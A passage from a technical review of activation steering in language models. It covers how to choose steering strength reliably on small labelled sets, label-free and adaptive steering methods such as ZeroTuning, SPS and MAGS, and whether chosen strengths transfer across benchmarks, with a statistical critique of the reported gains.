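| 10 | 240 | 1 | 2,400 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 6,000 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The coarser grid in the second row takes the same compute as the first and yields a setting almost as good, with a much less exaggerated lead. Real sensitivity curves are usually smoother than this model assumes, with neighbouring strengths performing alike, so skipping some of them should reduce performance even less. However, a coarse grid could miss a narrow peak altogether.

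Repeated samples and extra problems look equally useful in the table because the calculation is based on the assumption that a setting helps all problems to a similar extent. If a strength helps with algebra but hurts geometry, a set of 60 problems with too much algebra will favour it however many answers the researcher samples. Only more problems can fix that, so adding problems is better when labelled ones are available. Otherwise, repeated samples are still useful, and the ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend are a reasonable target.

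Another remedy is to select the strength with the one-standard-error rule, which comes from a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes it as a way to prefer simple models. For steering, the rule is to find the best score, calculate its standard error and choose the smallest strength that scores within one standard error of the best.

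Suppose the model solves 46 of 60 problems without steering, and 49, 50, 51 and 48 at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best score is 85%, with a standard error of 4.6 points, so any score above 80.4% qualifies. The rule chooses α = 0.25, the weakest setting that qualifies, with 81.7%. Since the general damage from steering grows with its strength, a weaker setting that does about as well is usually safer.

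*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that no principle sets the threshold at one standard error, and that a one-sided test at the 5% level would set it at about 1.6. In the example with ten equally good settings, the one-standard-error rule would choose no steering roughly four times in ten, instead of one in ten, so it reduces false winners but would still pick one roughly six times in ten.

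The rule can also be too cautious. Even with ten answers per problem, data noise keeps the standard error of the best score at 3.8 points, so the rule would often discard a real gain of 2 points. But data noise is mostly the same for every setting, so it largely cancels when the researcher compares two settings, and the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.6 points.

*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, found the same weakness in the original rule, which ignored the correlation between models scored on the same data and chose models that were much too simple. A modified rule that accounts for the correlation did much better. The standard error of the difference is also the better choice for a steering sweep with repeated samples.

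More elaborate rules may not be worth using on a small split. Hu and Tang tried choosing on one half of the problems and accepting the winner only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs with 16 problems, this ended 1.6 points below keeping the best, with a standard error of 1.2. Requiring a significant paired test lost more on the question-classification task, between 7 and 12 points of real improvement.

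### Checking the choice

Researchers can check how stable a choice is without generating any new answers. They draw 60 problems at random from the development split, with repeats allowed, apply the selection rule to their existing answers and record which strength wins. They repeat this a thousand times. A strength that wins 80% of the draws is a much safer choice than one that wins 20%.

This method is called a bootstrap. Hariri and colleagues point out that resampling the problems shows how much the result depends on which problems are in the set, but not how much it would change if the model answered them again. To measure both, the researcher has to rerun the model and apply the selection rule again each time. Fixing the random seed makes it easier for others to reproduce the same answers, but doesn't measure how much new answers would change the result.

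When there are too few problems for a separate test set, one can also split the same pool many times, each time choosing a strength on one part and scoring it on the other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) use a version of this to choose prompts, with problems that were not used to generate the candidates. They argue that the average of the held-out scores predicts performance on new problems better than the winning prompt's original score does.

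However, the paper's method gives every candidate a weight in each split instead of picking a single winner, and the weight depends only slightly on the candidate's score. If one candidate scores 80% and another 90%, their weights are about 47.5% and 52.5%. The result is therefore close to the average accuracy of all the candidates, which is not what someone who plans to use the best one needs. A researcher could choose a single strength in each split instead, but the paper's guarantees would no longer apply.

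A separate test set gives an unbiased score however noisy the choice was, but the score can still be imprecise if the set is too small. Hu and Tang compared their starting and final instructions on 64 new problems. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

Wang's rule of thumb, which helps to plan the size of the test, is that on most benchmarks, with one answer per problem, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same problems is about equal to the standard error of one model's score. At 80% accuracy on 280 problems, the standard error is 2.4 points, so a gain has to reach about 4.7 points to be significant. A 2-point gain would need about 1,500 problems to be significant.

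On MATH-500, at 80% accuracy, averaging many answers per problem could reduce the standard error of the difference between two models from 1.8 points to about 0.8 or less, enough to detect a gain of 2 points. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise, but Wang found that the data noise in the difference on this benchmark was typically less than half as large.

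## Can the strength be set without labelled problems, or vary as the model reasons?

Choosing a strength reliably can take hundreds of problems with known answers. Some methods instead use a signal that doesn't require known answers, such as how certain the model is about its next token. Others change the strength partway through a solution, or generate answers at many strengths and then choose among the answers.

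### Choosing γ by the model's certainty

The label-free version of ZeroTuning measures certainty with entropy. If the model gives each possible next token v a probability p(v), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Han and colleagues run the model on a batch of unlabelled inputs, average the entropy, and choose the attention heads and the γ that give the lowest average. The inputs can come from a separate set of similar questions or be the questions the model is about to answer.

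The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SST-5 asks the model to rate film reviews on a five-point scale.

| Task | No steering | Chosen without labels | Chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.2 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| SST-5 | 45.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| BoolQ | 69.6 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| LogiQA | 39.4 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| Average | 59.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 |

The label-free version achieved 94% of the average gain. However, Han and colleagues chose γ on the test questions, though without using the answers. Someone who receives questions one at a time would have to choose γ on other questions, and might do slightly worse. They mention only γ when describing this test, so it is unclear whether Han and colleagues also chose the heads by entropy.

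### When low entropy means a confident mistake

Suppose a film review is negative, and the model gives "negative" a probability of 70% and "positive" 30%. The entropy is 0.61. If another γ raises the probability of "positive" to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20, but the answer is now wrong. If a γ made the model answer "positive" to every review with complete certainty, the average entropy would be zero and the accuracy about 50%.

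Han and colleagues found such errors in individual reviews. The model often became more confident in an invalid answer, such as "neutral", as γ fell below 1. As γ rose above 1, it sometimes became more confident in a wrong answer before switching to the right one. For the negative review "the lower your expectations, the more you'll enjoy it", entropy was lowest at values of γ where the answer was invalid or wrong.

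Averaging over many reviews removed most of this problem. Below γ = 1, entropy fell misleadingly on uncertain reviews but rose on reviews where the model had been confident, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Above γ = 1, accuracy tended to rise in both groups. Average entropy was therefore lowest at or near the γ that gave the highest accuracy. This probably wouldn't work on a task where the model is usually wrong when it is confident.

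Even a well-chosen γ rarely fixes confident errors. On SST-2, ZeroTuning corrected over 80% of the wrong answers that had a probability below 0.5, but almost none of those with the highest probabilities.

Choosing γ by entropy is riskier for a long chain of thought. When Han and colleagues reduced the first token's attention almost to zero, the model tended to repeat itself. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its entropy is low, and the rule might choose a γ that makes a reasoning model loop. They tested the label-free version only on classification and multiple-choice tasks, where repetition matters much less.

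### Steering harder at uncertain steps

State-conditioned Progress-guided Steering (SPS) uses entropy to set when and how strongly to steer. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*. They designed it for cases where a model attempts a problem several times and a separate program picks the best attempt. The attempts often follow the same path, so extra ones may add little.

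SPS builds its vectors from 200 mathematics problems:

1. The model solves each problem, and the program measures the entropy of the first token of every thinking step.
2. At the 20% of steps with the highest entropy, the model writes 32 alternative next steps.
3. GPT-5.6 labels the alternatives as making progress or not, and the program drops the unclear ones.
4. For each alternative that makes progress, the program subtracts the average activation of those that don't.
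5. It groups similar points in the solutions into eight or ten regions, and averages similar directions within each region to get four to eight steering vectors.

This procedure needs no correct answers, but it relies heavily on GPT-5.6's judgement. Two computer scientists checked 200 of the labels and both accepted 86.5% of them.

When the steered model reaches a new step, an uncertainty gate compares the entropy H with τ, the 80th percentile of the entropies in the original solutions. If H is no higher than τ, the model continues normally. Otherwise SPS finds the region closest to the current activation, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it at every token of the step. The strength is

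α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × (F(H) − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ))

where F(H) is the share of the original steps with an entropy of H or less, so F(τ) is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues set α_min to 0.5. A step just above the gate therefore gets a strength of 0.5, a step at the 90th percentile gets 0.75, and the most uncertain steps get 1. Using the percentile itself as the strength would have squeezed all the values between 0.8 and 1.

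These strengths look very small. SPS scales its vectors to length 1, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 840 on text generated by Qwen3-1.7B. If activations at SPS's layer are about as long, its relative strength is at most 0.0012, less than a hundredth of the 0.14 in *FearCaut-Qwen*. Either the published formula leaves out a scaling step, or a very small intervention at the right moment has a large effect.

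### SPS's results

Zhang and colleagues tested SPS on four Qwen3 reasoning models, with four attempts per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives Pass@1 / Pass@4, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. LED, the method that usually scores closest to SPS, changes token sampling using predictions from the model's intermediate layers.

| Model | No steering | LED | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
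| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 / 61.1 | 50.3 / 65.0 | 53.1 / 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 / 72.4 | 67.8 / 75.1 | 69.7 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 / 75.2 | 69.7 / 79.0 | 71.0 / 81.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6 / 78.6 | 72.5 / 81.3 | 74.6 / 84.4 |

SPS raised Pass@1 by 3 to 4 points and Pass@4 by 6 to 9. Most of the gain came from the hardest competitions. Qwen3-4B's Pass@1 rose only from 94.5% to 95.2% on MATH-500, but from 63.3% to 70.0% on AIME 2025. The same model gained 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench, although the vectors came from mathematics. Answers on AIME 2024 became only 3 to 4% shorter, so SPS doesn't seem to work mainly by cutting solutions short.

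SPS beat all five rival methods in all 72 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, including on science, coding and commonsense benchmarks. This is more consistent than one would expect. On the three benchmarks with 30 problems each, its Pass@1 lead over the best rival was one to eight correct attempts out of 120. Such a difference has a standard deviation of about five attempts from sampling noise, so a rival should have come out ahead a few times.

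The most relevant control replaced the changing strength with a fixed one, chosen from 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on 200 labelled problems. This lowered the average score, as did steering at every step instead of only at uncertain ones. Shuffling the regions so that the vectors no longer matched the current activation caused the largest loss, a relative drop of up to 5% in Pass@4. Choosing the right direction for each step therefore seems to matter more than adjusting the strength.

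### Overthinking and underthinking

Always steering in the same direction can help on some problems and hurt on others. A model can overthink, by repeatedly checking an answer it has already found, or underthink, by abandoning a good approach too early. SEAL's vector always discourages reflection and changes of approach, so it should reduce overthinking but could make underthinking worse. This might be why SEAL slightly lowered QwQ's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems.

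*Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Yulin Li, Tengyao Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReBalance, which tries to correct both overthinking and underthinking. According to Zhang and colleagues, it builds a steering vector from typical examples of different reasoning modes, then adjusts the vector as the model reasons.

*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) moves activations back into a region where those from efficient reasoning steps cluster. Steps outside this region tend to lead to wordy solutions. The method uses quadratic programming, which can find the smallest move that satisfies a set of constraints. The size of the push then depends on how far the activation is from the region, but someone still has to set the region's boundary. The paper reports better reasoning with fewer tokens.

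### Separating when to steer from how

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to existing steering methods. The gate gives each token a value g between 0 and 1, and the method mixes the original activation h with the steered one, T(h):

h′ = (1 − g)h + g T(h)

If the existing method adds λv to h, the gated result is h + gλv. The gate g controls when this steering applies by scaling its strength from zero to λ.

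The gate at each layer is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability. For toxicity, the researchers trained it to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a classifier could separate 64 examples using chance differences. To reduce this risk, they first reduced the activations to the five directions along which the examples varied most.

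They tested the gate with three steering methods on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each combination, they reported the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity and MMLU scores within set limits. The gate lowered toxicity in all nine combinations. With contrastive activation addition on Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, toxicity fell from 25.5% to 13.7% without the gate and to 8.6% with it.

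A demonstration of steering a model away from bananas shows why the gate helps. Without a gate, contrastive activation addition at λ = 1 made the model continue a fairy tale with a passage about programming. With the gate, the model kept writing the fairy tale even at λ = 2.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues didn't test whether the gate improves reasoning. That test would need examples of the state that needs correcting, and a mistaken line of reasoning is harder to recognise than a toxic sentence. If the classifier can't separate the two groups, g stays near 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

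### Monitoring attention heads for errors

In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) try to detect reasoning errors directly. Their method, MAGS, samples up to eight solutions to each training problem and keeps the problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each attention head and problem, it subtracts the head's average output in the correct solutions from its average in the incorrect ones. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions of these differences, which form an "error subspace".

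During generation, MAGS calculates a score for each monitored head at every token:

score = ‖B(x − μ)‖²

Here x is the head's output, μ is its average output in correct solutions, and the rows of B are the error directions. If the score exceeds a threshold, MAGS changes the output to

x̂ = x − αBᵀB(x − μ)

For example, let μ = (1, 2), x = (4, 3) and the only error direction be (1, 0). The score is (4 − 1)² = 9. At α = 1, the corrected output is (1, 3), so the component along the error direction returns to its average of 1 and the other stays at 3. CREST also removes part of a head's output, but does so after every thinking step, whether or not anything seems wrong.

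The threshold is a chosen percentile of the token scores in correct solutions, so some corrections will happen even when the reasoning is fine. At the 99th percentile, a head would trigger a correction about three times in a typical correct solution of 300 tokens.

The error signal is weak for most heads. Li and colleagues tested all the heads in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems they had not used to build the subspaces. They gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token, and only a scattered minority of heads had an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. This hardly supports their description of the solutions as "highly separable". Solution length may also explain part of the signal, because wrong solutions are often longer and the highest token score tends to rise with length.

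Accuracy nevertheless rose in all eight tests. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.8 → 53.0 | 86.0 → 86.7 | 56.1 → 60.4 | 56.2 → 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4b-it | 61.4 → 64.8 | 89.9 → 91.3 | 56.0 → 60.4 | 58.7 → 60.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals with and without MAGS overlap for every model and benchmark, but this doesn't rule out a real gain, because both versions answered the same problems. More seriously, Li and colleagues compared six settings on MATH-500 itself, and the 53.0% they report for Llama is the best of the six. The settings with α below 1 scored between 49.2% and 50.2%, a gain of 1.4 to 2.4 points, compared with 5.2 for the best setting.

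MAGS also needs a comparison with random directions applied using the same trigger. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* found that random directions could work about as well as learned ones when the strength varied with the context, so the timing of MAGS's corrections might matter more than their direction.

### Answering at twenty strengths

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, avoid choosing one strength by having the model answer each problem at 20 values of the strength, α. They then take either the most common answer or the one that a separate reward model scores highest. To find the steering vector, they run the model on each question with a prompt asking for detailed step-by-step reasoning and again with a prompt asking for a direct answer. The vector is the main direction of the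 differences between the two sets of activations.

The table shows accuracy with standard sampling and with Fractional Reasoning. The last model is a large reasoning model, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on MATH-500.

| Model | Choice of answer | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Majority vote | 39.2 → 42.6 | 86.9 → 89.5 | 31.8 → 37.9 |
| | Reward model | 36.6 → 41.2 | 79.1 → 90.3 | 34.7 → 39.9 |
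| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Majority vote | 78.6 → 81.4 | 87.9 → 93.1 | 36.9 → 40.4 |
| | Reward model | 77.2 → 80.4 | 91.2 → 95.2 | 34.3 → 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Majority vote | – | 87.1 → 92.7 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
| | Reward model | – | 88.7 → 93.6 | 41.1 → 47.9 |

All the scores rose, but it isn't clear that the two methods used equal compute. Liu and colleagues say both generated the same number of answers, but answers get longer as α rises, and the paper doesn't report total tokens. Fractional Reasoning might have used more tokens than the baseline, or fewer if short answers at low strengths outweighed the long ones. The number of answers is also unclear, because the paper describes majority voting with 100 or 256 samples per problem and steering with 20 strengths. Some baseline scores come from other papers.

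The baselines also look weak. With majority voting, Llama scored 39.2% on MATH-500 without steering and 42.6% with steering. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 47.8% with a single unsteered answer. The distilled Qwen model's single-answer score on GSM8K was 78.6% here and 88.0% in SEAL's tests. Prompts and grading differ between papers, so some of the gain may come from correcting a poor setup.

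A better baseline would vary something that requires no access to activations, such as the sampling temperature. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, this gave much of the same benefit as varying the attention temperature.

Liu and colleagues also sketch a version in which α changes from sentence to sentence. It starts low and rises when a reward model gives the reasoning a poor score or the model's internal predictions become inconsistent. They illustrate this with one GSM8K problem, where it corrected an error that a fixed α did not, but they don't report its accuracy on a benchmark.

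### What remains to be tuned

All five of the methods in the table below still have settings that someone must choose.

| Method | Main settings | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroTuning without labels | 3: γ, which heads to edit, and how many | γ and heads by lowest entropy; 40% of the identified heads by default |
| SPS | 8: gate percentile, α_min, layer, number of regions, vectors per region, alternatives per step, their sampling temperature, number of problems | Percentile based on earlier research; layer with a probe; regions and vectors by diminishing returns; number of problems after comparisons on the test benchmarks; no reported search for the rest |
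| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | 4: λ, control sentences, number of directions kept, minimum classifier accuracy for a layer | λ from a sweep on the test measures; the number of directions from a separate comparison; minimum accuracy of 0 for toxicity and 0.75 for bananas |
| MAGS | 4: α, number of heads, number of error directions, trigger percentile | α and the number of heads from a sweep on MATH-500; no reported search for the rest |
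| Fractional Reasoning | 4: range of α, number of strengths, pair of prompts, rule for picking an answer | 20 evenly spread strengths; no reported search for the range |

If an adaptive method has four settings, trying three values of each gives 81 combinations. Tuning it on a small development split could therefore turn up more combinations that score well only by chance than a ten-point sweep over α would.

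Some of these settings should be easier to reuse than a raw α. The 80th percentile means the same thing in any model, however large its activations are. But a threshold fixed on one set of problems may behave differently on another. If a harder benchmark makes the model uncertain more often, SPS's gate will open at more than 20% of steps and the model will be steered more overall.

SPS also chooses its layer without searching over benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish steps that made progress from those that didn't, and steered at the layer where the probe did best. In all four models, steering also worked best at about that depth. This agreement is encouraging but may not hold for other methods, since Nwadike and colleagues found that probes were a poor guide to steering in their number puzzles.

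An adaptive method should at least beat a fixed strength tuned thoroughly on labelled problems. SPS beat a fixed-strength baseline, but only three strengths were tried for that baseline, and it still used SPS's gate and vectors.

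## Does a strength chosen on one benchmark help on another?

Tuning takes less work if one labelled set can serve several kinds of problem. For example, someone might choose a strength on MATH-500 (the source benchmark) and use it unchanged on AIME (the target benchmark). The transfer gain is the target accuracy at that strength minus the target accuracy without steering. Cai and colleagues measured transfer gains for several methods in RealControlBench, released in October 2026. It also tests whether steering can control instruction following, tool use, answer length and the recognition of unsafe commands.

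### Tuning on MATH-500, testing on AMC and AIME

Cai and colleagues built each intervention from 160 MATH-500 problems, chose its layer and strength on 60 others, and tested it once on the remaining 280. They then tested it without retuning on 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024.

Each of the 160 problems had two solutions, one by GPT-5.1 and one by the unsteered model. GPT-5.1's solution had to reach the correct answer, but the model's could be right or wrong. Qwen3-8B solves about 80% of such problems, so most of its pairs probably contrast two correct solutions. The vectors therefore point from the model's usual way of working towards GPT-5.1's, and may capture differences in wording and layout as well as better mathematics.

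Besides contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI), Cai and colleagues tested three other ways of getting a direction from these pairs:

- PCA uses the main direction of variation among all the activations.
- LAT (linear artificial tomography) uses the main direction of the differences within pairs.
- The linear probe method uses the weights of a classifier that separates the two kinds of solution.

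On Gemma only, they also steered with a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A prompted baseline asks the model for the desired behaviour in words, without steering. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of problems solved in brackets.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 (280 problems) | AMC 2023 (40) | AIME 2024 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No steering | 81.4 (228) | 60.0 (24) | 10.0 (3) |
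| | Prompted | 79.3 (222) | 57.5 (23) | 20.0 (6) |
| | CAA | 83.9 (235) | 60.0 (24) | 10.0 (3) |
| | PCA | 83.9 (235) | 60.0 (24) | 23.3 (7) |
| | LAT | 82.9 (232) | 60.0 (24) | 26.7 (8) |
| | Linear probe | 84.3 (236) | 60.0 (24) | 16.7 (5) |
| | ITI | 83.2 (233) | 57.5 (23) | 23.3 (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No steering | 48.6 (136) | 25.0 (10) | 6.7 (2) |
| | Prompted | 52.1 (146) | 22.5 (9) | 6.7 (2) |
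| | CAA | 46.1 (129) | 30.0 (12) | 10.0 (3) |
| | PCA | 48.9 (137) | 27.5 (11) | 10.0 (3) |
| | LAT | 49.6 (139) | 35.0 (14) | 3.3 (1) |
| | Linear probe | 51.8 (145) | 27.5 (11) | 3.3 (1) |
| | ITI | 47.5 (133) | 30.0 (12) | 3.3 (1) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | No steering | 50.4 (141) | 12.5 (5) | 0.0 (0) |
| | Prompted | 47.9 (134) | 7.5 (3) | 0.0 (0) |
| | CAA | 50.4 (141) | 12.5 (5) | 0.0 (0) |
| | PCA | 51.1 (143) | 12.5 (5) | 0.0 (0) |
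| | LAT | 49.6 (139) | 15.0 (6) | 0.0 (0) |
| | Linear probe | 51.1 (143) | 12.5 (5) | 0.0 (0) |
| | SAE | 49.6 (139) | 12.5 (5) | 0.0 (0) |
| | ITI | 50.7 (142) | 15.0 (6) | 0.0 (0) |

On Qwen3-8B, all five methods that edit the model's internal state raised the MATH-500 score, by 4 to 8 problems. Four of them raised the AIME score, and none raised the AMC score. LAT had the smallest gain on MATH-500 and the largest on AIME.

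The other models show no clearer link between results on the source and target benchmarks. With CAA, Llama solved seven fewer problems on MATH-500 but two more on AMC and one more on AIME. Of the 16 combinations of model and internal method, only PCA on Llama improved all three scores, by one problem each. Gemma solved no AIME problems under any condition, so its AIME results can't be used to compare the methods.

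The gains on MATH-500 are uncertain. The largest steering gain was nine problems, or 3.2 points, for the linear probe on Llama, while the prompt gained ten problems. At about 50% accuracy on 280 problems, a gain has to reach roughly 6 points to be significant, so it is hard to test whether these gains transfer to another benchmark.

The target sets are also too small to rule out transfer. If Qwen's largest MATH-500 gain, 2.9 points, carried over in full to AMC, Qwen would solve about one more of the 40 problems, so the unchanged AMC scores are only weak evidence that the gains don't transfer.

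A more practical calculation is to choose one method by its MATH-500 score and check its results on AMC and AIME. The linear probe had the highest MATH-500 score of the internal methods on all three models, tied with PCA on Gemma. On AMC, it solved one more problem with Llama and the same number with the other two models. On AIME, it solved two more with Qwen and one fewer with Llama. The net gain across both benchmarks and all three models was two correct answers out of 210.

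### From three AIME problems to eight

LAT's AIME result on Qwen3-8B looks dramatic as a percentage, because 26.67% is more than two and a half times 10.00%. In problems, it is a rise from 3 to 8 out of 30. In the best case, steering corrected five answers and spoiled none. The exact sign test then gives a two-sided p-value of

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

If steering spoiled one of the three originally correct answers, it corrected six others, and the p-value is 0.125. If it spoiled all three, it corrected eight others, and the p-value is 0.23. The total score doesn't show how many answers steering spoiled, but the p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold even in the most favourable case.

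LAT was also the best of five internal methods on this test. Multiplying the smallest p-value by five to correct for picking the best gives 0.31. This correction is rather strict because these methods are related, but some correction is necessary.

Every method's AIME gain on Qwen is measured against the same unsteered run, so the other gains aren't independent support. If that run happened to score low, every method would look better than it is. Even the prompt, which lowered Qwen's scores on MATH-500 and AMC, raised its AIME score from three problems to six. If the unsteered run had solved six, LAT would have gained only two problems.

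### Why was the unsteered score so low?

Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought, and a non-thinking mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its average AIME 2024 score, over 64 answers per problem, as 76.0% with thinking and 29.1% without. The 10% in RealControlBench is far below both, and LAT's 26.67% is slightly below the unsteered non-thinking score.

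Some difference in the setup, rather than chance, probably made the baseline this low. If the model solved each problem 29.1% of the time, it would solve three or fewer of the 30 in only about 1% of runs.

Cai and colleagues don't state the decoding mode or token limit for this test. In their separate test of shortening answers, they turned Qwen's thinking mode off, always chose the most probable next token and limited answers to 3,072 tokens. The unsteered MATH-500 scores in the two tests are close (80.6% and 81.4% for Qwen, 50.6% and 48.6% for Llama, and 48.4% and 50.4% for Gemma), so the settings were probably similar. By comparison, the Qwen team allowed up to 38,912 tokens for AIME.

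If so, the AIME gains might have come from answers that finished within the limit only when steered. That could explain why AIME scores rose while AMC scores didn't, since the harder AIME problems usually need longer solutions. Comparing completion rates or rerunning with a higher limit would test this.

It also means the experiment probably didn't test a large reasoning model while it was reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it are ordinary instruction-tuned models, and Qwen3-8B seems not to have been reasoning at length. The Qwen team reports that turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode adds 47 points on AIME 2024, nearly three times LAT's apparent gain.

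### Direction, strength or both

Researchers use "transfer" to describe several different results. A steering direction might still help on a new benchmark but need a different strength, the same strength might work only with a rebuilt direction, or both might work unchanged. The same possibilities arise when the model changes instead of the benchmark.

| Kept from the source | Refitted on the target | What the design tests | Example |
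|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and strength | Nothing | Whether the complete intervention works as it is | Cai and colleagues, across benchmarks; Zhuang and colleagues, across models |
| Direction | Strength | Whether the direction helps at any strength | *VERS*, across models |
| Strength | Direction | Whether the chosen number can be reused | SEAL's α = 1.0, across models |
| Nothing | Direction and strength | How much the method can achieve on the target | Cai and colleagues' own MATH-500 test |

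Freezing both the direction and the strength is the right test for someone who wants to use an intervention without collecting new labelled data. But if the score doesn't rise, the test can't show whether the problem is the direction, the strength or the layer, which Cai and colleagues also kept fixed. This kind of steering may also have little to improve on the target benchmark.

Running all four designs on the same target would help separate these explanations. Suppose the unsteered model scores 40%, and the source's direction and strength also give 40%. Retuning only the strength gives 46%, rebuilding only the direction gives 41%, and refitting both gives 47%. The direction transferred well, and the old strength caused most of the lost accuracy. The 6 points gained by retuning the strength alone are the transfer regret of the original choice. If refitting both had also given 40%, the lack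 of improvement could not be attributed to a failure of either part to transfer.

This comparison makes sense only if the two directions have the same length or α is a relative strength. It also requires a development split from the target benchmark. One year of AIME has 30 problems, which is too few for both a development split and a test set, though other years could provide more.

A study outside mathematics shows that relying on a single strength can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) used the same directions in ordinary chat and when models acted as agents with tools, and swept the strength in both settings. The fitted response curves levelled off at about the same height, although Pinto does not conclude from this that steering can achieve equally much in each setting. The strength needed to reach the curve's midpoint often differed. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B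 needed 62% of its chat strength, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 121%. In all five cases where Pinto could compare the effects reliably, steering looked stronger in the agent at some strengths and weaker at others.

### Directions often carry over between datasets

Several studies have found that a direction built on one dataset changes the same behaviour on others. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used only activations from mathematics problems to build vectors for how confident a model says it is. The vectors also shifted stated confidence in the expected direction on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the general-knowledge question set TriviaQA. The researchers kept the direction fixed but varied the strength, so they did not test whether one chosen strength works across datasets.

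In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) kept both fixed. They planted a hint in each question, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong answer, and steered models to mention the hint in their chain of thought. At α = 5, vectors built on the dataset being tested raised the rate at which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks and 6 on GPQA. Vectors built on the other datasets had similar effects, so the size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset being tested.

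For Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from all three datasets increased mentions of the hint on GPQA, even though the two built on other datasets had almost no effect on the datasets they came from. A vector that has little effect on its own dataset may therefore still work on another, as CAA perhaps did on Llama in RealControlBench. Testing a vector built on the target dataset as well helps distinguish a failure to transfer from a target that responds little to steering.

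Both studies measured a behaviour rather than accuracy. *VERS* shows why a change in behaviour may not predict a change in accuracy. It builds a direction that discourages Qwen3-1.7B from checking its work, and applies it at the same strength to several benchmarks. The table gives the results at α = 1.0.

| Benchmark | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −45.8% | −0.8 |
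| MATH-500 | −31.3% | −3.1 |
| Competition problems | – | −7.0 |

The edit shortens answers on both GSM8K and MATH-500, so the behaviour transfers, but it reduces accuracy more on harder problems. The direction came from the model's solution to a single AIME 2025 problem, and the edit had its worst results on that same kind of problem.

The pattern probably depends on how often checking helps. In 1,000 solutions, the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and 97% of those checks left the answer unchanged. Removing them saves tokens with little loss of accuracy. Before the other doubtful paragraphs, the model didn't yet have the right answer, so a check could still lead to it. In the AIME solution used to derive the direction, for example, doubt helped the model detect that it had calculated an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. Such useful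 checks are likely more common on harder problems.

Accuracy gains can also carry over to other benchmarks. SEAL and SPS both raised scores on LiveCodeBench with vectors from mathematics, and CREST used the same share of attention heads for every task. However, SEAL did poorly on mathematics in CREST's tests, which suggests that a test's setup may matter as much as its subject.

### Strengths are less portable

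*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) gives more direct evidence about strength. Its method translates a teacher model's activations into a student model's activation space to correct the student's errors. The researchers tested the same grid of layers and strengths on 20 pairs of models, first with factual questions and then with GSM8K. On GSM8K, a low strength of 0.25 was best in 99.4% of configurations, and strengths of 0.8 or more corrected no errors on average.

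The ranking of student models by how well they responded to steering also reversed between the two subjects, so a model that responds well on one may respond poorly on the other. A strength chosen on factual questions could be far too high for arithmetic. The maps for translating activations failed across subjects too, so retuning the strength alone might not have been enough.

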